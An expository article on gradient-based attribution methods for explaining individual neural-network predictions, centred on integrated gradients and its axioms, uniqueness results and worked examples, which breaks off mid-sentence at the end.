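# Limits of gradient-based attribution for explaining individual model predictions

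## What gradient attributions compute and what they are asked to explain

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models, mainly neural networks. Such a method takes a model and one input and returns an attribution, a list of numbers that assigns each input feature a share of the prediction. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. In a loan model the features might be income, age and existing debt. The methods need little computation, because the software that trains neural networks already computes the derivatives they use, and researchers apply them in fields from medicine to space weather. What the numbers mean is less settled. Whether a heatmap over a chest X-ray shows why the model returned "pneumonia" depends on what the method computes and on what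 the reader means by a reason.

A trained model can be treated as a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, and returns an output $f(x)$. Its weights are set during training and stay fixed while a prediction is explained. A classifier returns one score per class, and an attribution explains one of those scores, normally the highest. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of $f$. Its entry $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the other features stay fixed.

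Predictions from linear models have a standard attribution. If $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_d x_d$, feature $i$ contributes $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$ to the change in output from a baseline $x'$ (*Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, 2025). The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image or an average record. Neural networks are not linear, and their predictions have no unique attribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each method uses its own rule to choose one.

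### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, $a_i = \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a picture, the saliency map, which shows where a tiny change in a pixel would move the class score most. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

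$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

On the linear model above, this gives exactly the standard contributions with a baseline of zero. On a curved function, it treats the slope at the input as constant all the way back to zero.

Both kinds of map tend to look noisy. Nothing in training keeps a network's gradients smooth, so they can jump about between neighbouring inputs. Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), was to add random noise to the input many times over and average the resulting maps:

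$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + g_n)$$

Each $g_n$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists the usual settings as 50 copies and a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The same averaging can also be applied to other gradient methods.

Integrated gradients (IG) is the best known of the family. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it as

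$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is taken moves from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ along a path, which in IG is a straight line. The integral is the average derivative with respect to feature $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the feature's total change from baseline to input. The attributions add up to the change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

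Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$a_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Completeness provides a check on the approximation. The attributions should sum to the difference in outputs, and if they don't, $m$ should be raised. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used 100 steps and two baselines, an all-zero signal and random noise, because the choice of baseline can change the result. The check detects a poor approximation of the integral but little else, and it can't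 show whether a baseline is sensible, because the attributions can sum to the correct total with any baseline.

The reason for integrating at all shows up in a one-feature example from Sundararajan and colleagues. A ReLU, the commonest building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

with baseline 0 and input 2. Below $x = 1$ the function is just $x$, with slope 1. Above $x = 1$ it stays flat at 1, with slope 0. The output therefore rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, yet the gradient at the input is 0. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. SmoothGrad hardly helps: with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from 0 to 2, fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred lands below 1, so the average slope stays under 0.01. The function has saturated, and no method that looks only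 near the input can tell that $x$ ever mattered.

The slope is 1 along the first half of IG's path and 0 along the second, so the average slope is one half. The feature moves by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in output. With $m = 5$, the sum uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, two of which have slope 1, and comes to 0.8. This is 0.2 short of the change in output, so the completeness check shows that five steps are too few. With 101 steps, the sum is 0.99.

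### Other local methods

Researchers usually compare IG with several other "local" explanation methods, which also explain one prediction at a time rather than the model as a whole.

Occlusion goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. When applied to one feature at a time, the score for feature $i$ is the output at $x$ minus the output with feature $i$ replaced by a baseline value. Occlusion needs no gradients, but it requires a separate run of the model for every feature or patch, and the map depends on the patch size.

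LIME samples inputs near $x$, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Since the samples are close to $x$, they may all lie in a flat region like the one in the saturation example.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added to a set of other features, taken over all such sets. Values for absent features are drawn from a baseline or from sample data. There are $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, so in practice programs estimate the average. KernelSHAP, for instance, uses weighted regression on a sample of subsets (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

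Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed to its input. The rules for dividing vary, and the choice affects the attributions. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) shows that one common version reduces to gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs.

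Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks and usually computes gradients only back to the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small feature maps. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map, uses the averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a coarse heatmap of regions that favour the class.

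Counterfactual explanations identify a small, meaningful change to the input that would alter the prediction, rather than assigning scores. An example is "the model would have approved this loan if the income had been 4,000 higher".

### Three questions about one prediction

Someone looking at a single prediction may want to know how the output would respond if a feature changed slightly. This is model sensitivity, which the gradient measures by definition. They may instead want to know how the difference between this prediction and a baseline prediction divides among the features, which is what IG and SHAP compute. Or they may want a sample-specific reason, meaning a fact about this input that accounts for this output, such as which features were sufficient or necessary for it.

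An example from Ancona and colleagues shows that inputs can rank differently by gradient than by their share of the output, with both rankings correct. A linear model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar would return more in the second. Measured from a baseline of zero, the first investment contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second contributes 10,000.

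Now suppose a bank lends to anyone whose forecast reaches 100,000. The first investment is sufficient for the loan, because it brings in 105,000 alone, and it is also necessary. The second is neither. If the bank raises its threshold to 110,000, the loan still goes through, but now both investments are necessary and neither is sufficient. The higher threshold changes the reasons for the decision but not the gradient or the division of the forecast.

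The difference between measuring a slope and dividing a prediction among inputs is just as clear in a trained network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos, and compared explanations at 500 points. With signs taken into account, plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with gradient times input and LRP (between −0.08 and 0.02). This is partly because the inputs were centred on zero, so multiplying by them often flips a sign. But the researchers also applied the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and IG to the true equations, without a network, and each result fell into the same cluster as the corresponding network scores. The disagreement therefore comes largely from the formulas and would remain even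 if the network were perfect. IG and SHAP, given the same baseline, produced similar scores.

In practice people often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves introduced attribution as a way to find which pixels "were responsible for a certain label being picked", which is a question about reasons. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026), a space-weather study, used IG to find which inputs "drive" the model's detections. The researchers chose IG for completeness and for its guarantee that a feature which alone changes the output gets a nonzero score, but both properties concern the difference from a baseline. Others use IG and SHAP to judge what would happen if a feature changed. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a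 clinical-trial study that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect. The main dispute about these methods is whether a division of the difference among features can be used as a slope or a reason.

Raising the income field in a loan model shows how the model uses income, but not what would happen to a borrower who got a raise, because the borrower's debts and spending would change too. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal claims about the outside world only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

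### Faithfulness, plausibility and specificity

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model does, and it has a definite meaning only relative to a stated test. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made the dependence explicit. Their measure of *un*faithfulness takes a random change $I$ to the input, uses the scores $a$ to predict how much the output will drop, and averages the squared error:

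$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot a - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The best scores then depend on which changes $I$ the test allows, so the claim that IG is faithful is incomplete without specifying the test. If $I$ changes one feature at a time by an infinitesimal amount, the best scores are the plain gradient. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the best scores, once multiplied by the input, are those of occlusion. A different distribution over subsets of features yields Shapley values. If the only change allowed is the full jump from input to baseline, every complete method is perfectly faithful, including methods that disagree with IG on every feature.

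The most common tests are removal tests, which delete or replace highly scored features and measure how the output changes. One variant keeps only the top features and tests whether they are enough to preserve the model's original confidence; another removes them and measures how much confidence drops. Even within one such test, which method does better can depend on how many features are removed. On an image of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but IG's ranking did better after about 20 pixels.

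Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark common in the horse pictures. A faithful heatmap for that model highlights the watermark and looks wrong, while one that highlights the horse looks right but hides the model's reliance on the watermark. Suppressor variables cause a similar problem. These features are unrelated to the target but improve prediction because they let the model cancel noise in another feature. A faithful method may well give them high scores that a domain expert would question.

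Specificity is the degree to which an explanation changes when the model, the input or the output being explained changes. A heatmap that stays the same when the model's weights are scrambled does not depend on them, so it lacks model specificity. An edge detector has no model specificity because it traces outlines in a picture without consulting a classifier. Sample specificity is the degree to which the explanation changes with the input. Yeh and colleagues note that the most stable explanation possible is a constant one, identical for every input, which is also worthless. Class specificity is the degree to which the explanation changes with the output being explained. Maps for "car" and "truck" on the same photograph should differ if they are to help explain why the model chose one over the other. Specificity does not guarantee faithfulness, since random numbers drawn afresh for each model,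 sample and class would differ every time without explaining anything.

### The trouble with "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" is a confusing term in this literature because it has three main meanings. Model sensitivity is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The Sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the baseline and input differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. In statistics, sensitivity is the true-positive rate, or how often a test detects a property that is present. Bilodeau and colleagues use the statistical meaning because they treat a user reading an attribution as someone running a hypothesis test, and they note the clash in a footnote. Their "specificity" is likewise the true-negative rate, or how often a test correctly reports that a property is absent, rather than specificity to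 a model, sample or class.

"Sensitivity" also has less common meanings. Yeh and colleagues use it for how much an *explanation* changes when the input changes slightly, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses it for the effect of dropping the top-scored features. Because the word has several meanings, a reader who learns that IG "satisfies sensitivity" could easily conclude that a high IG score marks a feature where a small change would move the output, but in the saturation example the IG score is 1 and the model sensitivity is 0.

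## Proofs about integrated gradients: what the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues based their case for IG on six requirements, including the Sensitivity axiom. They turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of left some doubt about whether the data, the model or the attribution method was at fault. For example, when the output drops in a removal test, the method may have found the pixels that mattered, or the altered picture may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A proof about the method avoids that problem, but it may not establish the properties a user needs.

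### The six axioms

Each axiom concerns a model $f$, an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and the attributions $a_i$.

- Sensitivity axiom: if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $a_i \neq 0$.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give equal outputs for every possible input, they get equal attributions, however they are built.
- Dummy: if $f$ does not depend on feature $i$ at all, then $a_i = 0$.
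- Linearity: if $f = \alpha g + \beta h$, the attributions for $f$ are $\alpha$ times those for $g$ plus $\beta$ times those for $h$.
- Completeness: $a_1 + \cdots + a_d = f(x) - f(x')$.
- Symmetry: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, and if $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $a_i = a_j$.

Completeness matters most when the output is itself a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues mention insurance premiums calculated from credit data, where the attributions are amounts of money and ought to add up. Linearity means that if a model averages two networks, its attributions are the average of theirs. Dummy stops a method from crediting a feature that the model ignores. (The 2017 paper calls it "Sensitivity(b)", one more use of an overworked word.)

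Implementation invariance is less obvious, and two popular methods violate it. One is LRP. The other is DeepLIFT, which also passes scores backward through the network but works from the difference between each neuron's value at the input and its value at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

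When $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. When $x_1$ is below 1, neither expression is positive and both networks return 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same values for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Derivatives obey the chain rule, so the intermediate steps of a calculation don't affect the final gradient. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule generally fails. Two training runs could end with different weights that compute the same function, and a user who wants to understand that function would get two different explanations from DeepLIFT.

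### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$ be the straight line from baseline to input, and let $\varphi(t) = f(\gamma(t))$ be the output along the way. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side term by term gives

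$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt$$

and each term is the IG attribution of one feature. The argument uses nothing about training, data or the meaning of the features. An untrained network with random weights satisfies completeness just as well as a good classifier.

Networks with ReLUs have kinks, so a proof of completeness for them cannot assume that $f$ has derivatives everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that $f$ is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, yet its slope is 0 at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions that are Lipschitz, meaning that the change in output is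 never more than some fixed multiple of the change in input, and that have derivatives at almost every point of the path itself.

Common networks meet the Lipschitz condition, but the condition on the path can fail. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line between them runs along the crease $x_1 = x_2$, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so IG is undefined for this input. Exact ties are rare in practice, but inputs close to the crease cause a different problem, described below.

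### Other paths, and the link to cost sharing

The proof of completeness never needed the line to be straight. For any smooth path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$, one can define

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

and the same argument shows that these attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Methods of this form are called path methods, and IG is the one with a straight path. All of them satisfy implementation invariance, dummy and linearity as well, because they use only the gradient of $f$, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients.

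The path can nevertheless change the answer completely. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 6. On the straight line, the point at time $t$ is $(2t, 3t)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3t$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2t$, so

$$a_1 = 2\int_0^1 3t\,dt = 3, \qquad a_2 = 3\int_0^1 2t\,dt = 3$$

If $x_1$ moves from 0 to 2 before $x_2$ moves from 0 to 3, the output stays at 0 while $x_1$ moves, because $x_2$ is still 0. The attribution of $x_1$ is therefore 0. The output then rises to 6 while $x_2$ moves, so the attribution of $x_2$ is 6. The opposite order gives 6 and 0. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the attributions for this function by drawing the path inside the rectangle between baseline and input. The area under the path is the attribution of $x_1$, and the area above it is the attribution of $x_2$.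 The areas always add up to 6, and bending the path can produce any split in between.

Economists had studied this problem decades earlier. Suppose several departments share a telephone system, $x_i$ is the demand of department $i$, and $f(x)$ is the total cost. Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, named after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, increases all demands in proportion from zero to their actual levels and charges each department its average marginal cost along the way, multiplied by its demand. This is the IG formula with a baseline of zero. Billera, Heath and Raanan turned the idea into a pricing rule for joint costs, according to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), and in 1978 they applied it to internal telephone bills.

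The main theorem about such rules is in Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). It assumes that zero demand costs nothing, the cost function has continuous derivatives, extra demand never lowers the cost, and no one pays a negative share. Under these assumptions, a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction between the baseline and the input. The average can cover infinitely many paths, so even then the three axioms allow an enormous family of rules. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves from its own set of axioms that a given path determines the formula, but the choice of path remains open.

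### Two answers for a minimum

The Shapley value is one member of Friedman's family. It averages over all $d!$ orders in which the features could switch, one at a time, from baseline value to input value. On $x_1 x_2$ with input (2, 3), the two orders give (0, 6) and (6, 0), which average to (3, 3), the same as IG. The two methods often disagree, however, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3).

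The straight line passes through the points $(t, 3t)$. Since $x_1$ is always the smaller number, the derivative along the path is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and IG attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. For the Shapley value, suppose $x_1$ switches first. The output stays at $\min(1, 0) = 0$ until $x_2$ switches and raises it to 1, so $x_2$ gets the full attribution. If $x_2$ switches first, $x_1$ gets the full attribution. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2.

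Both answers add up to 1, and both methods satisfy all six axioms. Symmetry doesn't decide between them, even though the minimum treats its two inputs alike, because the axiom applies only when the features have equal values, and here they are 1 and 3. IG gives the credit to the feature that limits the output as both grow in proportion. The Shapley value treats each feature as either absent or fully present, so the two are equally necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

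The Shapley value has practical drawbacks. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 features, so there are 10,000! possible orders for switching them from the baseline to the input, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The partly switched images may also look like nothing in the training data. These are reasonable grounds for choosing IG, but the axioms don't address computation or unfamiliar inputs.

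The gap between the methods can be much wider. For $f = x_1^{100} x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output, because $x_1$ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors. The Shapley value splits the output equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, call the equal split naive for this function. Their criticism is fair if credit should follow the number of multiplications, but the equal split reflects the fact that setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

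### The uniqueness claims and their repair

Besides claiming that IG satisfies the axioms, the 2017 paper made two uniqueness claims that turned out to be false as stated. Citing Friedman, it stated that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It then stated that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

The appeal to Friedman fails because neural networks are not cost functions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) compared the two settings in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Brightening a pixel may lower a class score, whereas extra demand never lowers a cost, so attributions for neural networks must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also makes paths that double back legitimate, and Friedman's family does not include these paths.

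For the product $x_1 x_2$, one such path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the rectangle through (2, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 3) back to the start, and then goes to (2, 3) by way of (2, 0). On the loop, $x_2$ gains 6 as it rises with $x_1$ at 2, and $x_1$ loses 6 as it falls with $x_2$ at 3. The final stretch adds another 6 to $x_2$. The attributions are therefore −6 for $x_1$ and 12 for $x_2$, which sum to 6 as completeness requires. The method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Yet raising $x_1$ never lowers the output anywhere in the rectangle, so no average of monotone paths could give $x_1$ a negative score. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies these four axioms is an average of paths if the paths are allowed to double back.

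Paths that double back can even violate the Sensitivity axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues had described as a consequence of completeness. Take $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and let the path go through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). While $x_1$ moves, $x_2$ is 1 and the output stays at 0. The output rises only when $x_2$ returns to 0, so $x_2$ gets a score of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0, even though only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input. This can't happen with IG, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives every unchanged feature a score of zero.

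Lerma and Lucas found the fault in the symmetry claim. Since the axiom applies only to features with equal baseline values and equal input values, a method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Their own example is a little complicated, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler one:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Two features that change by the same amount move together, so symmetry holds. In the product example, the changes are 2 and 3, the path is $(2t^4, 3t^9)$, and the attributions are about 1.85 and 4.15 rather than 3 and 3. Lerma and Lucas called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines without justification. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) bends the path for a practical reason, to reduce noise, and argues that its method also preserves symmetry.

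Lundstrom and his co-authors added axioms to repair the claims. Non-decreasing positivity is the one that restores Friedman's theorem. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. This excludes the loop that gave $x_1$ a score of −6.

The symmetry claim depends on affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The curved path above violates this axiom. Measuring $x_1$ in units twice as large changes its value from 2 to 1 and the model to $2x_1x_2$. The path becomes $(t, 3t^9)$, and the attributions shift from 1.85 and 4.15 to 0.6 and 5.4, though only the units have changed. Under scale invariance, the path must have the same shape for all inputs, apart from stretching, and symmetry then requires that shape to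 be a straight line.

Three other results single out IG without assuming a path. The first uses proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ and input (1, 3), the output is 64, which IG divides into 16 and 48. The Shapley value gives 19 and 45, which violates proportionality. The second result uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares a feature $i$ in one model with a feature $j$ in another. If the slope for $i$ is nowhere greater than the slope for $j$ between baseline and input, then the score of $i$ per unit of change in the feature must not be greater than that of $j$ either. A feature that doesn't change from its baseline value must get a score of zero. The third result starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$, and requires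 credit in proportion to the exponents. It extends this requirement to other functions through their Taylor approximations.

In the table, "all methods" means any rule that takes a model, an input and a baseline and returns one score per feature. Analytic functions are those that equal their Taylor series near every point. "Networks" means feed-forward networks built from analytic layers, ReLUs and maxima, considered only where their attributions exist.

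| Axioms | What they single out | Among | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Weighted averages of monotone path methods | All methods | Analytic functions and networks |
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | IG | Methods with a single monotone path | Analytic functions and networks |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | IG | All methods | Analytic functions and networks |
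| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | IG | All methods | Analytic functions; networks too if non-decreasing positivity is added |
| Credit in proportion to exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation | IG | All methods | Analytic functions |

IG is unique in several rigorous senses, but the axioms that rule out the Shapley value are the less familiar ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning. It suits investors who all contribute dollars, but it is harder to see why it should hold for a model that adds a person's rescaled age and blood pressure.

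Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attributions between the layers inside a network, proposes another axiom. If the coordinates are rotated so that a layer's activations lie along a single axis, that axis should receive all the attribution. The post justifies this by arguing that hidden layers have no natural coordinates, which is plausible, but the argument is much weaker for inputs such as income and age. The post's proof sketch also relies on the unrepaired form of Friedman's theorem, so it needs an additional assumption such as non-decreasing positivity.

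### What the axioms leave out

None of these theorems selects a baseline. Three of the results in the table derive the path, although Sarpong and Commey write that each characterization of IG fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline can matter as much as the path. For $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), IG attributes 1/2 to each variable from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ from a baseline of (1, 0). Apollo Research said it had no principled way to choose a baseline.

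The axioms also don't guarantee stability. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that if the model's gradient changes at a limited rate as the input changes, so does IG, but that IG may not do so for networks with ReLUs or maxima. Take the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0). At (1, 1.01), $x_2$ is larger along the entire path, so IG attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1.01 to $x_2$. At (1.01, 1), it attributes 1.01 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the credit from one to the other, even though the output is the same.

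The axioms constrain how a method divides credit, but they don't define a correct explanation that the division has to match. At the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives the same scores, 1 and 0, to $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and to a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero would reduce the first model's output to 0 and leave the second unchanged. The attributions therefore satisfy every axiom without showing whether $x_2$ was necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved a much more general result, that attributions can leave a user no better off than guessing.

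Even completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, is disputed. In the discussion under Apollo Research's post, one reader argued that nobody needs completeness and doubted that any sensible method could have it. The reply was that scores without some such bound hardly count as attributions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which follows causal links between features, keeps completeness but gives up another standard axiom by design. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. They suggest using the less common axioms to judge where IG is suitable.

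The best defence of the axioms is that they exclude methods with worse faults. The plain gradient violates the Sensitivity axiom in the saturation example. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two older ways of making heatmaps, can also violate it, because they pass nothing back through a ReLU that is off at the input. DeepLIFT and LRP can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues also used IG to find a design flaw in a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target. Several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine the atom and atom-pair features.

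This defence is convincing for the Sensitivity axiom and implementation invariance, where a violation is hard to excuse, but weaker for completeness. On $x_1 x_2$ with input (2, 3), occlusion gives each feature a score of 6, because resetting either one to zero removes the entire output. The scores sum to 12 rather than 6, so occlusion violates completeness, even though each score correctly measures the effect of removing that feature.

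## Calculations on small functions: sensitivity, contribution and reasons

Each IG score is the product of the feature's displacement (its change from baseline to input) and the model's average sensitivity to that feature along the path. The displacement doesn't depend on the model, so all the information about the model is in the average. IG scores therefore reflect model sensitivity, but mostly at points other than the sample, and multiplied by a displacement that can dominate the result. They do not give sample-specific reasons, because they don't show which features were sufficient or necessary for the output. Both points are easy to check by hand on small functions.

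### One model, two samples

Take $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the samples (1, 4) and (3, 0). The output is 6 for both.

| | Sample (1, 4) | Sample (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 4) | (6, 0) |
| IG, baseline (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |

The linear model applies the same slopes, 2 and 1, to both samples. With a baseline of (0, 0), $x_2$ has the higher score in the first sample and $x_1$ in the second only because the features' displacements from the baseline differ between the samples. The change in ranking therefore doesn't mean that the model relied on different features. Dividing a score by its displacement recovers the slope, except where the displacement is zero.

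The output at the baseline (2, 2) is also 6, so there is no difference to explain. IG still returns −2 and 2 for the first sample, because moving from the baseline to the sample lowers the output by 2 through $x_1$ and raises it by 2 through $x_2$. The value $x_1 = 1$ therefore gets a negative score with this baseline and a positive score with the other. Both scores are correct comparisons, but each can be interpreted only relative to its baseline.

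In a nonlinear model the slopes change along the path, so the average depends on the sample too. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0), the average model sensitivity to $x_1$ is half the value of $x_2$. It is 1.5 on the path to (2, 3) and 5 on the path to (2, 10), so $x_1$ gets a score of 3 in the first sample and 10 in the second, although its value is 2 in both. The difference in scores reflects a real difference between the samples, since $x_1$ has more effect when $x_2$ is large. But the average also includes the sensitivity at scaled-down versions of the sample, which are not the input being explained. At (2, 3), the model sensitivity to $x_1$ is 3, twice the average along the path.

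To measure how much these quantities can differ, Higgs and colleagues compared their network's scores with the same formulas applied to the true Lorenz-63 equations. Excluding one variant of LRP, the magnitudes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching formula, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Anyone who tested IG against the true slopes would have concluded that it had failed, even though it had accurately computed a different quantity.

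### Slopes and contributions

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution because it describes the response to infinitesimal changes around the input. They call methods "global" if they measure a feature's marginal effect relative to a baseline. These names are confusing because "local" elsewhere describes any method that explains a single prediction, which both kinds do. The distinction is still useful. As Samek and Müller put it, gradient analysis explains the change in a prediction rather than the prediction itself. Ancona and colleagues see gradients as the right tool for deciding how to alter an input, for example to fool a classifier with a tiny perturbation, and baseline methods as the right tool for measuring the effect of a feature's presence.

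IG, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion are all global in this sense. Occlusion may look like the odd one out, because it needs no gradients, but with a baseline of zero its score can take the same form:

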